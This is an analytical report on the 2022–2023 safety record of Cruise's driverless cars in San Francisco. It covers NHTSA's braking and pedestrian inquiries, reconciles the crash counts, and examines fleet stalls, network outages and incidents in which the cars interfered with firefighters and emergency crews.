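Since December 2022, NHTSA had also been investigating a more common kind of collision, in which a Cruise car braked hard and another road user hit it from behind. The inquiry, PE22-014, also covered Cruise cars that became immobilised. NHTSA had three crash reports when it opened the inquiry, all involving cars with a safety driver on board. Two of the crashes caused injuries, and Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM's Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues* reported that one of the injured people was a cyclist.

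A Cruise spokesman told CBS News that police had issued no tickets and that the cars had been reacting each time to aggressive or erratic behaviour by others. That explanation is plausible for the first three reports, in which someone was approaching quickly from behind. It does not explain two further crashes that NHTSA added in October 2023, in which the Cruise cars had braked with no obstacle ahead, according to Reuters' *US auto safety agency investigating two new GM Cruise crash reports*.

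NHTSA asked Cruise for data on every time the automated driving system braked at more than 0.4 g, a rate that slows a car by almost 9 mph each second. The first request covered June 2021 to December 2022 and included driving with and without safety drivers. By the time NHTSA closed the inquiry in August 2024, it had analysed 7,632 hard-braking events.

That total is very weak evidence about safety, because NHTSA selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". It would include a sharp stop for a child as well as one for no reason. Cruise maintained that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers did.

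NHTSA determined that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which involved a vulnerable road user and caused injury. These four account for all the injuries in the inquiry, so they must include the two injury crashes from the original reports, which both happened with a safety driver in the car. At most two of the four, then, involved driverless cars.

In August 2024 Cruise filed recall 24E-067, which covered its whole US fleet of 1,194 cars. It listed three possible causes of the unexpected braking:

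- The software wrongly predicted where a vehicle or cyclist close behind was about to go.
- The sensors lost precision because the other road user was so close.
- The car responded to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the road user behind.

The loss of precision at close range is relevant to the 2 October crash, in which the lidar could barely detect the pedestrian in front of the bumper. In the braking cases, poor information made the car stop when it should probably have kept going, but on 2 October it contributed to the car moving when it should have stopped.

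Cruise identified only eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to the defect. It said it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and was filing the recall to resolve the inquiry. The remedy was a set of updates to perception, prediction and planning that Cruise had already made during 2023 and while its fleet was off the road. Cruise may have counted eight collisions rather than ten because it described the defect more narrowly, limiting it to vehicles and cyclists that suddenly approach from behind.

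### Pedestrians in crosswalks

On 26 August 2023, just over five weeks before the dragging, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian. The car had been waiting at an intersection and started moving when the light turned green. The pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk. The car tried to swerve and stop but hit the pedestrian at 1.4 mph, Laing and Welch (2023) reported in *Federal regulators are investigating whether Cruise robotaxis are risky to pedestrians*. The pedestrian went to hospital with knee pain.

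This collision and the one on 2 October both began with a Cruise car accelerating from a green light while someone was in, or about to enter, the crosswalk ahead. Reports of injuries in these two collisions led NHTSA to open its pedestrian inquiry, PE23-018. NHTSA also cited two public videos of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Insurance Journal (2023) described both videos. In one, the car steered towards a person walking a dog before braking, and the person paused and pulled back on the leash. In the other, the car appeared to narrowly miss four pedestrians, including two small children, and continued down the street. Cruise replied that its cars had tracked all the pedestrians in both cases, and that it had since made changes to give people more space.

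If Cruise's reply is accurate, the software tracked where everyone was and still drove the car close to them. That would suggest a planning rule that allowed too little room, rather than a failure to track someone. The behaviour also partly resembled the car's acceleration towards an occupied crosswalk on 2 October.

The video with the children probably predates the dragging by several weeks. In August, Fortune mentioned a similar video posted three days before the fire truck collision, though it may not be the same one. The date of the dog walker's encounter is less certain. San Francisco told NHTSA in August that some of the incidents it had recorded involved Cruise cars failing to yield to vulnerable road users, so concern about how the cars behaved around pedestrians predated the dragging.

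When NHTSA opened the inquiry, a Cruise spokeswoman responded that the company's record over 5 million miles was still better than that of comparable human drivers. Her response again relied on the human-driver benchmark and did not address whether the cars left pedestrians enough room.

### What the 1,113 conflicts were

The inquiry's total of 1,113 pedestrian conflicts depends heavily on how NHTSA defined a conflict in *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023). The definition covered actual contact, evasive moves that someone made or that appeared necessary, and near misses that anyone involved merely perceived. NHTSA asked for events that related, or might relate, to a car encroaching on a pedestrian in any of these ways, and Cruise searched its own records for them.

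The 1,113 conflicts may include both frightening encounters and pedestrians hesitating while a car slowed down, so the total is not a count of people whom Cruise cars nearly hit. The request covered June 2021 to October 2023 and included cars with and without safety drivers. Calculating a driverless rate would require knowing how many of the conflicts and miles involved cars without safety drivers.

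The 2 October crash is almost certainly one of the inquiry's five pedestrian collisions. The column in NHTSA's closing table for reports from outside Cruise's submission contains two crashes with injuries, which match the August and October reports that NHTSA cites in the same document. The overall total, after removing duplicates, is five collisions and three injuries, so it should include both reports.

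That leaves at most four pedestrian collisions before 2 October, two of them with injuries. One was the August crash. Another may be described in a report that NHTSA listed in its information request. That report has a lower number than the August one, and NHTSA's numbers appear to rise over time, so the incident probably came earlier. The remaining two could in principle have happened later in October 2023, because the request covered the period up to the end of that month.

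All ten braking crashes have lower report numbers than the dragging, so they probably all came before it.

### Reconciling the counts

The five incidents involving vulnerable road users in the million-mile report can't be the same five as NHTSA's pedestrian collisions. In the million-mile report, all five road users touched a stationary car. In NHTSA's five collisions, the Cruise car "took avoiding action" each time, so it must have been moving.

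| Count | Period | Driving covered | Collisions | Injuries | Includes 2 October? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's first million miles | 2021 to February 2023 | Driverless only | 36 | 1 collision with a reported injury | No |
| NHTSA's braking inquiry | Probably all before 2 October 2023 | With and without safety drivers | 10 | 4 | No |
| Cruise's braking recall | June 2021 to October 2023 | With and without safety drivers | 8 that may be related | Not given | No, as it covers only rear-end collisions |
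| NHTSA's pedestrian inquiry | June 2021 to October 2023 | With and without safety drivers | 5 | 3 | Almost certainly |

The differences in scope also explain why Cruise reported no injured vulnerable road users in its first million miles while NHTSA found four in the braking inquiry alone. Cruise excluded all miles driven with a safety driver, and at least two of the four injuries happened with one in the car. If Cruise's count was complete, any that happened without a safety driver must have come after February 2023. None of the ten report numbers in the braking inquiry matches the pedestrian reports that NHTSA identified, so there is no sign that any injury was counted in both inquiries.

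Anyone looking for warnings in Cruise's record would have needed to consider collisions both with and without a safety driver aboard, because the same software ran in both kinds of car. A fault that injured a cyclist when a safety driver was aboard could also do so without one. Cruise was entitled to report its driverless record separately, since a safety driver can prevent a collision or cause one.

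NHTSA's closing table also shows that Cruise submitted 34 crash reports to the pedestrian inquiry, nine of them with injuries, which may matter more for the dragging than any of the figures above. Only five were pedestrian collisions. Cruise apparently included the others because NHTSA had also asked about "collision response incidents", which it defined as collisions around which the ADS failed to keep detecting and correctly classifying what was involved, and did not respond appropriately.

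That definition should probably not be read strictly, which would mean that Cruise had up to 29 other crashes with a fault much like the one on 2 October. NHTSA told Cruise to include anything that might be related and to count multiple reports of one incident separately. NHTSA's closing summary describes the wider group only as reports about the cars' general behaviour after a collision, so many of them may have been routine.

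For each crash, NHTSA asked whether the car had lost track of the other party afterwards, whether it had pulled over, stopped in its lane or made an emergency stop, and whether it had then resumed driving. The answers would show what the earlier collisions were like, but the closing summary gives only the totals.

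## Why did Cruise cars stall and block streets in groups?

Cruise gave four reasons for its stalls, none of which was a collision. At the CPUC hearing on 7 August 2023, Prashanthi Raman said that Cruise had logged 177 vehicle retrieval events (VREs) between 1 January and 18 July, 26 of them with a passenger in the car. Over almost 2.1 million driverless miles, a car got stuck about once every 11,500 miles. Raman said the rate had improved to one every 30,000 miles by June.

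Raman also gave a misleading rate of one VRE with a passenger on board every 79,000 miles. Cruise seems to have divided all its driverless miles, including those its cars drove empty, by the 26 such VREs. If half the miles were empty, a passenger would have got stuck about once every 39,000 miles driven with a passenger on board.

Cruise's record looks no worse than Waymo's. Waymo's cars stopped 58 times during public rides over what the company called hundreds of thousands of miles, or at least once every 17,000 miles or so. The two companies used different definitions, so the comparison is rough.

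### Four ways to get stuck

| Cause | Share of VREs | Approximate number | What kept the car there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product faults | 54% | 96 | A problem with something like a door, window or tablet, and no driver to sort it out |
| Interference by the public | 22% | 39 | Someone slashed a tyre, broke a window or got in the car's way |
| Remote assistance | 17% | 30 | Staff ordered the car to stop too early, out of caution |
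| Lost service | 7% | 12 | The car lost contact with Cruise's internal systems and made a minimal risk stop |

The largest category is also the vaguest. Raman's examples would be trivial in an ordinary car, where the driver could reach over and shut the door. But Cruise probably also counted as product faults the cases where a car's software couldn't find a way past an obstacle, since they don't fit any of the other three categories. There must have been some such cases, because in about a quarter of all VREs, field staff got the car going without touching it, for example by clearing debris out of its way.

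The remote assistance figure is more surprising, since part of that team's job was to get cars moving. Raman said the staff had been overly cautious and that Cruise was improving their training and decision trees. She didn't explain why they couldn't reverse the order, but it was probably because a car in a minimal risk condition generally shifted into park and waited for a field team.

Lost service caused the fewest VREs in 2023, but it is the only one of the four causes that can easily stop many cars at once, because a failed server can affect every car that depends on it.

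### Why somebody had to go to the car

Robert Mason, the judge at the hearing, asked why the companies couldn't drive a stopped car away by remote control. David Margines of Waymo answered that video takes time to reach the operator and commands take time to get back to the car, so an order to brake might arrive too late. Matthew Wood said Cruise's position was very similar.

In 37 percent of vehicle retrieval events (VREs), the field team had to do something to the car itself before it could continue, and in 34 percent they took it back to a Cruise facility. Only about 1 percent ended with a tow truck.

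Cruise said that it resolved these cases in 14 minutes on average. San Francisco (2023), in its application for a rehearing of the CPUC's decision, objected that Cruise had not said when it started counting. It could have started when the car stopped, or only when staff decided that someone had to retrieve it, in which case the average stop lasted longer than 14 minutes.

### The outages of 2022

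On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), which drew on internal company documents. Staff couldn't see where the cars were, talk to the people inside them, or use the system for getting stopped cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson said the cars had been able to pull over using backup systems, but the documents described them as stopped in the street.

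The same month, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a long-serving Cruise employee sent a letter to the CPUC. *Cruise Robotaxi Whistleblower Claims Service Is Buggy, It Launched Too Early* (Nedelea, 2022) quoted the letter's claim that cars regularly got stranded "individually or in clusters." Sometimes the backup systems also failed, the writer said, and the cars kept blocking the lane until a tow truck came. TechCrunch, which obtained the letter, could not confirm that the writer worked at Cruise. The letter would be weak evidence on its own, but it described clusters a month before the biggest one made the news.

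On the night of Tuesday 28 June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars were disabled over 90 minutes after losing their connection to a Cruise server, according to internal messages seen by WIRED. An eyewitness said in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) that as many as 20 of them stood at the corner of Gough and Fulton Streets for about two hours. Around midnight, near Golden Gate Park, a driver named Calvin Hu was stuck with stationary Cruise cars in front of, beside and behind him, and escaped by driving over the kerb of the median. San Francisco later dated the incident to 29 June, probably because it ran past midnight.

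The lost server connection explains why so many cars failed together, but not why they stopped in traffic lanes and crosswalks. Cruise told WIRED that its cars were programmed to pull over and turn on their hazard lights when they had a technical problem, but it did not answer questions about the cars that had stopped in traffic. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, thought the lost connections might also have breached Cruise's permits, because California required a working two-way link between a driverless car and the staff overseeing it.

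Some clusters may have formed without any outage, when one stalled car trapped the next. A week earlier, a passer-by in the Tenderloin district saw one Cruise car stopped in a crosswalk and, a few minutes later, two more stuck behind it. A fourth then arrived and began to steer around them, so whatever had stopped the first three had not stopped the whole fleet.

### Buses and trains

San Francisco's transport agency reported in *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (SFMTA, 2023) that 15 percent of the city's 92 unplanned stops from 2022, or about 14, involved several Cruise cars at once. Some stops lasted a few traffic light cycles and others lasted hours. At least one caller complained that people were driving on the sidewalk to get past.

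Of the 92 reported stops, 88 percent were on streets used by Muni's buses, trains and streetcars, where a stopped car could delay them. The true share may be lower, because a stop was counted only if somebody was there to report it.

The clearest example began when a driverless Cruise car failed to give way to a Muni train at 11:05 p.m. on 30 September 2022. The train, with about 140 people on board, had rung its bell and started across a four-way stop at Carl and Cole Streets when the car entered the intersection too. They did not collide, but the car blocked the line for seven minutes and the passengers had to get off. San Francisco (2023) described the incident from the train's video in its motion to suspend Cruise's new permission.

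The city added that a 15-minute delay in the Market Street subway causes two and a half hours of further delay across the system. A seven-minute blockage on a surface line late at night would probably have caused much less delay.

### North Beach, 11 August 2023

The day after the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion, about ten of its cars stopped in the narrow streets of North Beach with their hazard lights on and blocked the traffic behind them. Cruise gave two different explanations.

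The first reason Cruise gave was "wireless connectivity issues", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023). Police confirmed that the crowd at the Outside Lands music festival in Golden Gate Park that weekend had overloaded the mobile network. Text messages between a Cruise manager and Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, indicated that this had affected Cruise's ability to reroute the cars remotely. Peskin said Cruise was considering building its own mobile network. However, the festival was more than four miles from North Beach, where the cars stalled.

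Five days after the jam, Cruise said that connectivity had not caused it after all. According to Cruise's new account, in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then came into contact with the car, prolonging the delay. Other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it, and getting them all moving took about 15 minutes.

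The two explanations are largely compatible. Cruise still said that limited bandwidth had slowed its advisers' guidance to several cars, so the first car may have stopped because of the pedestrian and stayed there because of the network. Peskin similarly said that, whatever disabled the cars, the staff couldn't reach them quickly enough to move them. It is unclear how much of the lag affected North Beach and how much affected the cars near the park, several of which field staff had to move.

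A poor connection alone should not have stopped ten cars. Cruise told KTVU that its cars could drive without remote advisers during network problems. In March it had made a similar claim to NHTSA about the Origin, a purpose-built vehicle it was developing. The Origin would carry SIM cards from three networks and keep driving through an outage for a certain time unless it needed to call staff. San Francisco concluded that, if the network was to blame, at least some of the cars in North Beach must have needed help. That seems right, and it fits the second explanation better. One car needed help, and the others had little room to get around it. That car stayed where it was while it waited for an answer, unlike the car on 2 October.

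Cruise cars also stalled near the park that night. Oreskovic (2023), in *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco*, relayed a report that a police officer took control of one and drove it out of the way but could not move the others, so the street had to close.

By 11 September, San Francisco had received more than 40 reports of incidents involving more than one Cruise car, over half of them from August. The city did not know whether the cause was the technology, a shortage of remote advisers or more driving. Publicity may also have raised the number of reports, since people who had read about the North Beach jam were more likely to report the next one.

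### Six hundred incidents or 177?

In mid-August 2023 the city counted more than 600 reported street incidents since driverless cars had started operating. That total isn't directly comparable with Cruise's 177, because it covers every company's cars over a longer period and includes erratic driving and illegal manoeuvres as well as stops. Some callers also couldn't tell a Cruise car from a Waymo. Cruise counted only retrievals of its own cars, but it could search company records instead of relying on people to call.

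The two sides also disagreed about the trend. Raman told the hearing the rate of VREs had fallen throughout 2023. Julia Friedlander, speaking for San Francisco, said things were not getting better and June had been the worst month so far. Both could be right, because Raman meant stalls per mile, Friedlander meant incidents per month, and the cars were driving more. Cruise's rate would also fall if remote staff got better at freeing cars without sending anyone out, even if the cars stopped just as often.

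Friedlander had a stronger objection to Cruise's count. The city had recently reviewed a handful of its most worrying incidents with the companies, which had classed none of them as a VRE or a minimal risk condition. Raman said the definition was a reasonable choice at short notice, when the CPUC had not supplied one, and acknowledged that Cruise had not had time to check every entry.

A count of retrievals can miss incidents that put workers at risk. On 17 May and 5 June 2023, driverless Cruise cars drove into work zones and stopped only when a flagger (a worker directing traffic) stepped in front of them. After the first incident, the car left, circled the block and came back to the same site twice more. If the cars drove away without a field team, neither incident would have counted as a VRE.

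A few days after the North Beach jam, another Cruise car drove into wet concrete at a city paving site and got stuck. It stalled because it drove somewhere it shouldn't have, which makes the incident more relevant to the dragging than a stall caused by a faulty door.

### What NHTSA concluded

NHTSA opened PE22-014, its inquiry into braking and stalls, in December 2022. It was concerned that a stalled car could strand its passengers in a traffic lane, make other drivers swerve into oncoming traffic or a bike lane, and delay emergency vehicles. It had heard about stalls from Cruise, the press and the city's transport agencies, but did not know how many there had been. Cruise's spokesman told CBS News that such stops were rare and had not caused any crashes.

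The evidence NHTSA reviewed supported him on the crashes. When NHTSA closed the inquiry in August 2024, it found that none of the stalls it had reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. It judged that the risk depended heavily on where a car had stopped and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. It did not say how many cases it had reviewed, and the recall that accompanied the closure dealt only with braking.

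San Francisco sometimes overstated its case on this point. In September 2023 it told the CPUC that it had already reported, in its January letter, stops that caused rear-end collisions. In that letter's general description of the hazards, SFMTA had written only that stops "can cause" such collisions.

Most of the city's complaints were about delays rather than crashes, so a train waiting seven minutes for a Cruise car to move would not appear in NHTSA's finding. NHTSA had also raised the risk of slowing down emergency vehicles at the start, but it did not return to that risk in its closing summary.

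### Depending on remote staff

There is still fairly little research on how these operations centres work. In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) studied two of them for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, with industry support. They recommend that companies treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it doesn't add risks of its own.

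Developers told Rudin and colleagues that, so far, cars request and receive remote assistance while fully stopped, which helps explain the stalls. A car that needs advice in the middle of a street has to wait there, and how long it blocks the street depends on how quickly someone answers. Some centres assign each staff member a fixed set of cars, while others queue requests for whoever is free next. A queue can work well when requests come in one at a time, but a festival crowd or a network fault can make many cars request help at once. Rudin and colleagues advise companies to plan their staffing for such swings in demand.

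They also distinguish between a car asking staff for help and staff stepping in unprompted, for instance by ordering a car to make a minimal risk stop. Cruise's 30 or so premature stops seem to have happened because staff stepped in unprompted. Better sensors or more staff would not necessarily have prevented them, because someone misjudged when to intervene.

They take from aviation the lesson that no single failure should be able to disable a system, which is roughly what the lost server did to dozens of Cruise cars in June 2022. They propose ten measures for judging an operations centre, including how often staff recover vehicles, how often they force a minimal risk stop and how long the centre is out of action.

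Other driverless cars have had such problems too. San Francisco had warned in its rehearing application that driverless cars needed to keep working when the power, the traffic signals or the mobile network failed, because the city most needed clear streets at those times. That summer, a Cruise car had reportedly blocked traffic for about 30 minutes at an intersection where the signal was out. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and others in the middle of them, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the following afternoon.

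## How did Cruise cars interfere with fire and emergency crews?

When driverless cars got in the way of San Francisco's firefighters, officers wrote up each case and sent it up the chain of command. The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023) collects the reports from April 2022 to August 2023. They are good evidence of what the cars did but weaker evidence of why, because the crews couldn't see what the software had detected or what remote staff were doing.

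### Cruise's share of the reports

At the CPUC hearing on 7 August 2023, Jeanine Nicholson, the city's fire chief, showed a slide giving a total of about 50 written reports of interference that year. She said the total had since risen to 55, because five more reports had come in over the weekend. On 16 August the city counted nearly 60 since April 2022. These totals cover every company's driverless cars.

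Excluding duplicates, the reports describe 68 incidents up to 21 August. Of these, 46 involved Cruise and 21 involved Waymo, and in one the company is unclear. By the day of the hearing, there had been 54 incidents, 35 of them involving Cruise.

Between 1 January and 18 July 2023, crews reported 24 incidents with Cruise cars and 17 with Waymo's, but Prashanthi Raman of Cruise told the hearing that its cars had driven about ten times as many driverless miles in the city as all other companies' cars combined. If so, crews reported an incident about once every 87,000 miles for Cruise and once every 12,000 for Waymo. The mileage comparison is Cruise's own, but even if it is far off, interfering with fire crews was not unique to Cruise's software.

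Reports about Cruise rose from seven in July to 15 in the first three weeks of August. Some of the longer-term growth came from better reporting. In late April, a senior officer who believed many incidents were going unreported told battalion chiefs to make sure crews wrote them up, and in June crews began using a special form. Neither change explains the jump in August, but publicity around the CPUC's decision might.

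### Five kinds of interference

*CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) sorts the incidents into two kinds of bad stop and three kinds of bad driving. The crews' reports include a Cruise example of each of the five.

| Kind | Example | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking travel to an emergency | 5 April 2022: a Cruise car stopped beside a garbage truck, leaving no room for an engine on its way to a fire | The garbage truck's driver ran back and moved the truck |
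| Blocking a fire station | 21 August 2023: a car stopped outside a station and kept a ladder truck from answering an alarm | The crew switched off the truck's lights, and the car eventually left |
| Intruding on operations | 20 April 2023: a car edged towards firefighters and hoses at a working fire | The crew wedged a block against its tyre, and remote staff took 8 to 10 minutes to back it out |
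| Contact or a near miss | 13 July 2023: a car passed a truck that was about to reverse into its station and narrowly missed the firefighter guiding it | The car never slowed down |
| Unpredictable driving near a scene | 6 August 2023: a car kept reversing and moving forward behind an engine | A ladder truck couldn't take up its proper position |

More than half of the Cruise reports describe cars at or near a scene where crews were already working.

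Waymo cars caused most of the station blockages. Nicholson told the hearing that driverless cars were stopping outside stations, so other crews had to respond from further away. But no report before 21 August identifies a Cruise car as having kept a crew from leaving on a call. In June, Waymo cars had kept the same engine from leaving on calls twice in three days.

### Fire hoses

California law forbids driving over a fire hose. San Francisco told the CPUC that an empty hose can catch in a car's wheel and axle and sweep firefighters off their feet, while a full one can burst and cut off the water. The city knew of at least two hoses that Cruise cars had run over. The crews' reports describe four cases, including one in which a car stopped on top of a hose.

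- **12 June 2022:** Large hoses full of water lay across the road at Anza Street, supplying a working fire. An empty driverless car came to a complete stop in front of them, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph. The crew didn't name the company, but a senior officer attributed the incident to Cruise and wrote, "These things are going to hurt someone."
- **24 January 2023:** A Cruise car rapidly approached a crew putting out a fire on a sidewalk and stopped on their hose, between them and their engine. An officer spoke to Cruise's staff over the car's intercom, and it took them another five minutes to move it.
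- **9 May 2023:** A car ran over several lengths of hose outside Station 2, along with two fittings that let crews run several smaller hoses. A senior officer put the damage at several thousand dollars. The city said this happened during a drill.
- **21 August 2023:** At about 4:20 a.m. other drivers were turning round to avoid a burning vehicle. A Cruise car approached very fast, drove over the crew's hose and stopped just short of the engine. It then moved about 50 feet away and blocked a side street. It was there for about 45 minutes in all.

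In the first case, the car had stopped for something, so it is unlikely that its sensors missed the hoses. More likely, either its software classified the hoses as safe to cross or remote staff let it continue.

Matthew Wood of Cruise told the hearing that the company had worked with the fire department to improve how its cars dealt with caution tape and hoses full of water. The last of the four cases happened two weeks after the hearing.

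### Two fires in July

At about 1:30 a.m. on 26 July 2023, a firefighter was laying a large hose from a hydrant to supply crews at a fire on Balboa Street. A Cruise car drove up, stopped right beside the engine where the firefighter was working, and stayed for about half an hour. San Francisco told the CPUC that someone had directed the car out remotely. The crew recorded only that it drove away and that they had not contacted Cruise.

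The firefighter worked around the car and finished every task needed to put out the fire. The car made the work more dangerous, but the report describes no delay in fighting the fire.

A much shorter incident twelve days earlier was probably worse. At 3:50 a.m., flames were coming out of a top-floor window of an occupied apartment building on Post Street. A Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the street with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where the arriving fire truck could have raised its main ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then moved the truck to the far side of the street. Once the truck was out of its way, the car drove off.

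Nicholson told the hearing that a fire can double in size in one minute. The length of a stop is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters, though the reports don't show that losing the ladder position harmed anyone in the building.

### Tape, wires and a collision message

A storm on 21 March 2023 knocked trees onto the overhead wires that power Muni's trolleybuses. Transit staff cut the power, and firefighters closed part of Clay Street with caution tape and folding signs because some wires still hung low across the road.

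Two Cruise cars drove through a line of tape, hit a wire and caught it on their rooftop equipment. They continued uphill through a second line of tape until the tension in the wire stopped them. Two Cruise employees took manual control, and the cars had to go back half a block before the crew could free them. The officer in charge pointed out that the cars had not recognised that they had hit the wire or dragged it for half a block. A live wire would have made the collision much more dangerous.

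The officer inferred this from the outside, but the inference is reasonable because the cars kept going until the wire held them back. So six months before the pedestrian crash, Cruise cars had hit something and pulled it along the road.

In another case, a car seems to have detected contact and then moved anyway. On 31 May 2023, a Cruise car crept to within about three feet of a parked fire engine while its crew was preparing to put equipment away. Following the department's instructions, an officer pushed a sensor on the car's side to make it stop. The car stopped briefly, and all four screens inside showed that it had reported a collision. It then moved to within 18 inches of the engine's bumper, turned into the opposite lane and parked alongside the engine. A few minutes later, the message disappeared and the car drove away.

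The officer heard nobody on the speaker, so it is unclear whether remote staff had authorised either movement. But the message suggests that Cruise's software treated a firefighter's push as a possible collision, and that this did not stop the car from moving.

### The ambulance on 14 August

The most serious allegation against Cruise concerns a pedestrian hit by a human driver at 7th and Harrison Streets on the night of 14 August 2023. Harrison Street has four one-way lanes there. According to the ambulance crew, a fire engine and a police car were protecting the pedestrian in the left two lanes, and two Cruise cars had stopped in the right two. Police tried to take manual control of the Cruise cars but failed. The crew then had to find an officer to move the police car before the ambulance could leave. The pedestrian died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital, and the crew wrote that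 the delay had contributed to the poor outcome.

In a statement to KTVU, Cruise acknowledged that two of its cars had encountered the scene (*San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*). TechSpot reported that Cruise denied they had delayed the ambulance. The Standard, a San Francisco news site, reviewed Cruise's video and other data and found that three of its cars had been there and two had left. The AI Incident Database, which lists The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023), now describes the case in its title as one where later reports cleared Cruise of fault.

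The crew's claim that the delay contributed to the patient's death is weak. In one report, the crew blamed the delay "no matter how minimal", and two days later the department was still trying to find out how long it had lasted. The patient was already unresponsive, with no pulse in the limbs, when the ambulance arrived. The crew gave more detail to support its claim that the ambulance lost some time, describing which vehicle had to move and why. But Cruise's video is better evidence of where its cars were, so the case is not a sound basis for saying that Cruise contributed to a death.

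### What the cars were supposed to do

Greg Dieterich of Cruise told the CPUC that the company's cars had three main responses to an emergency vehicle. If the emergency vehicle was approaching from behind or in the oncoming lane, the car would pull over. If the car detected a siren but not the vehicle itself, it would stop at the line before the next intersection. In rare cases, such as when the emergency vehicle was in cross traffic, the car would stop in its lane.

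These rules make sense for a moving fire engine but are less helpful when the engine has parked and an ordinary driver would go around the block. On 6 August, an officer thought an engine's flashing lights had made a Cruise car stop behind it.

Switching off emergency lights sometimes helped, apparently because the cars responded to the lights by waiting, even when that put them in the way. It worked outside the blocked station on 21 August. At a crash scene on 6 August, police turned off their lights and moved the patrol car protecting the crews so that a Cruise car could reset and turn away. Switching off the lights failed on 11 August, and a ladder truck on its way to a call had to drive over construction cones to get past.

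Cruise had a fair point that police and firefighters gave it conflicting instructions. Raman said the company had learned that police wanted its cars to stop in place, while firefighters sometimes wanted them to get out of the way.

Darius Luttropp, the deputy fire chief, wanted the cars to stay out of emergency scenes. He said they also needed to recognise cones, caution tape, folding signs and people directing traffic. At a drill on 14 April, a Cruise car stopped at the cones around the work area, then drove into the area and through a stream of water.

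Missing a hand signal could be more dangerous. On 12 June 2023 a fire officer was holding back traffic while a fire engine reversed. Human drivers stopped, but a Cruise car drove towards the officer, who had to move out of its way. One of the firefighters guiding the engine turned to look, and the engine hit a parked car. The Cruise car did not hit anything, but it could still have counted as involved in the crash under NHTSA's definition.

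Talking to Cruise's staff was also slow. Firefighters didn't usually carry phones at a fire, and several times they waited minutes for a car's window to roll down so they could speak to someone. Nicholson and colleagues reported that when both companies reviewed incidents with the city, they blamed some of them on mistakes by remote advisers.

San Francisco also could not impose its usual penalty for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, which for a human driver was a $490 fine and a point on their licence. The city could ticket a driverless car for parking violations, but state procedure for moving violations was written on the assumption that a driver would be there to sign the notice.

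### Construction zones

Road crews had similar trouble when Cruise cars entered their work zones on 17 May 2023, near 22nd and Ocean Avenues, and on 5 June, near Bacon and Cambridge Streets.

The first car's two return visits are more revealing than its original mistake. Wood told the hearing in August that after one car encountered an emergency scene, Cruise could close the location to its whole fleet. In May, Cruise either had no such process for construction or didn't use it, since even the car that had just been there came back. A flagger could stop the car, but this gave it no lasting information that the street was closed.

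### Why the two sides' numbers don't match

Cruise told the CPUC that its cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times between 1 January and 18 July 2023 and had got through without help 98 to 99 percent of the time. It said remote assistance resolved all but 17 of the remaining cases, and those 17 included the ones that needed a retrieval. Two retrievals involved San Francisco first responders, and Cruise said the responders had been able to get around the car in both.

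Cruise must have used a very broad definition of an encounter. Its figure is equivalent to one every 12 or 13 miles, while Waymo reported about one active emergency vehicle every 100 miles, based partly on driving in other cities. The San Francisco Fire Department answers over 160,000 calls a year, or roughly 87,000 in the period Cruise chose, so Cruise's figure averages nearly two encounters per call. Many cars can pass the same scene, and police stops may count too, but an average that high suggests that most encounters involved little more than driving past.

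The bigger difficulty is that Cruise counted an encounter as a success if its car got through, while the firefighters were reporting whether the car had got in their way. The car on Post Street that made a crew lose its ladder position drove off once the truck had moved, so Cruise could have counted that encounter as handled by the car itself or resolved by remote assistance.

By Cruise's own figures, the cars needed help about 1,700 to 3,400 times, or roughly 8 to 17 times a day. Cruise did not tell the hearing how long those cases lasted or where the cars waited.

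Cruise's count of two retrievals also looks incomplete. On Clay Street in March, its employees had to take control of two cars, and firefighters had to untangle the cars. That doesn't fit Cruise's description of responders simply getting around them. Cruise's keyword search may have missed the case.

The fire department's count, by contrast, almost certainly misses some incidents, because it depends on busy crews noticing a problem and writing it up. It also includes a few minor ones, such as one on 17 June in which a Cruise car with a person in the driver's seat slightly slowed a truck. Because nobody recorded the times a Cruise car caused no problems, the reports can't show what share of encounters went wrong.

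Matching the crews' reports to Cruise's logs by time and place would have settled much of this. But by the time of the hearing, three days before the CPUC voted on Cruise's expansion, the city and the companies had reviewed only a handful of incidents together.

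## How did Cruise and its regulators read the record at the time?

On 16 December 2022, NHTSA announced its inquiry into Cruise's hard braking and stalls. The same day, Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. The inquiry was still open when the CPUC approved the request the following August and when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian that October.

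### One inquiry for two problems

*U.S. opens safety probe into autonomous driving system in GM's Cruise vehicles* (Shepardson, 2022) reported that NHTSA's inquiry covered 242 cars. NHTSA thought the braking and the stalls were probably separate problems, but it investigated them together because both turned Cruise cars into unexpected obstacles. Grouping them this way was sensible because the agency couldn't yet see what the software had done.

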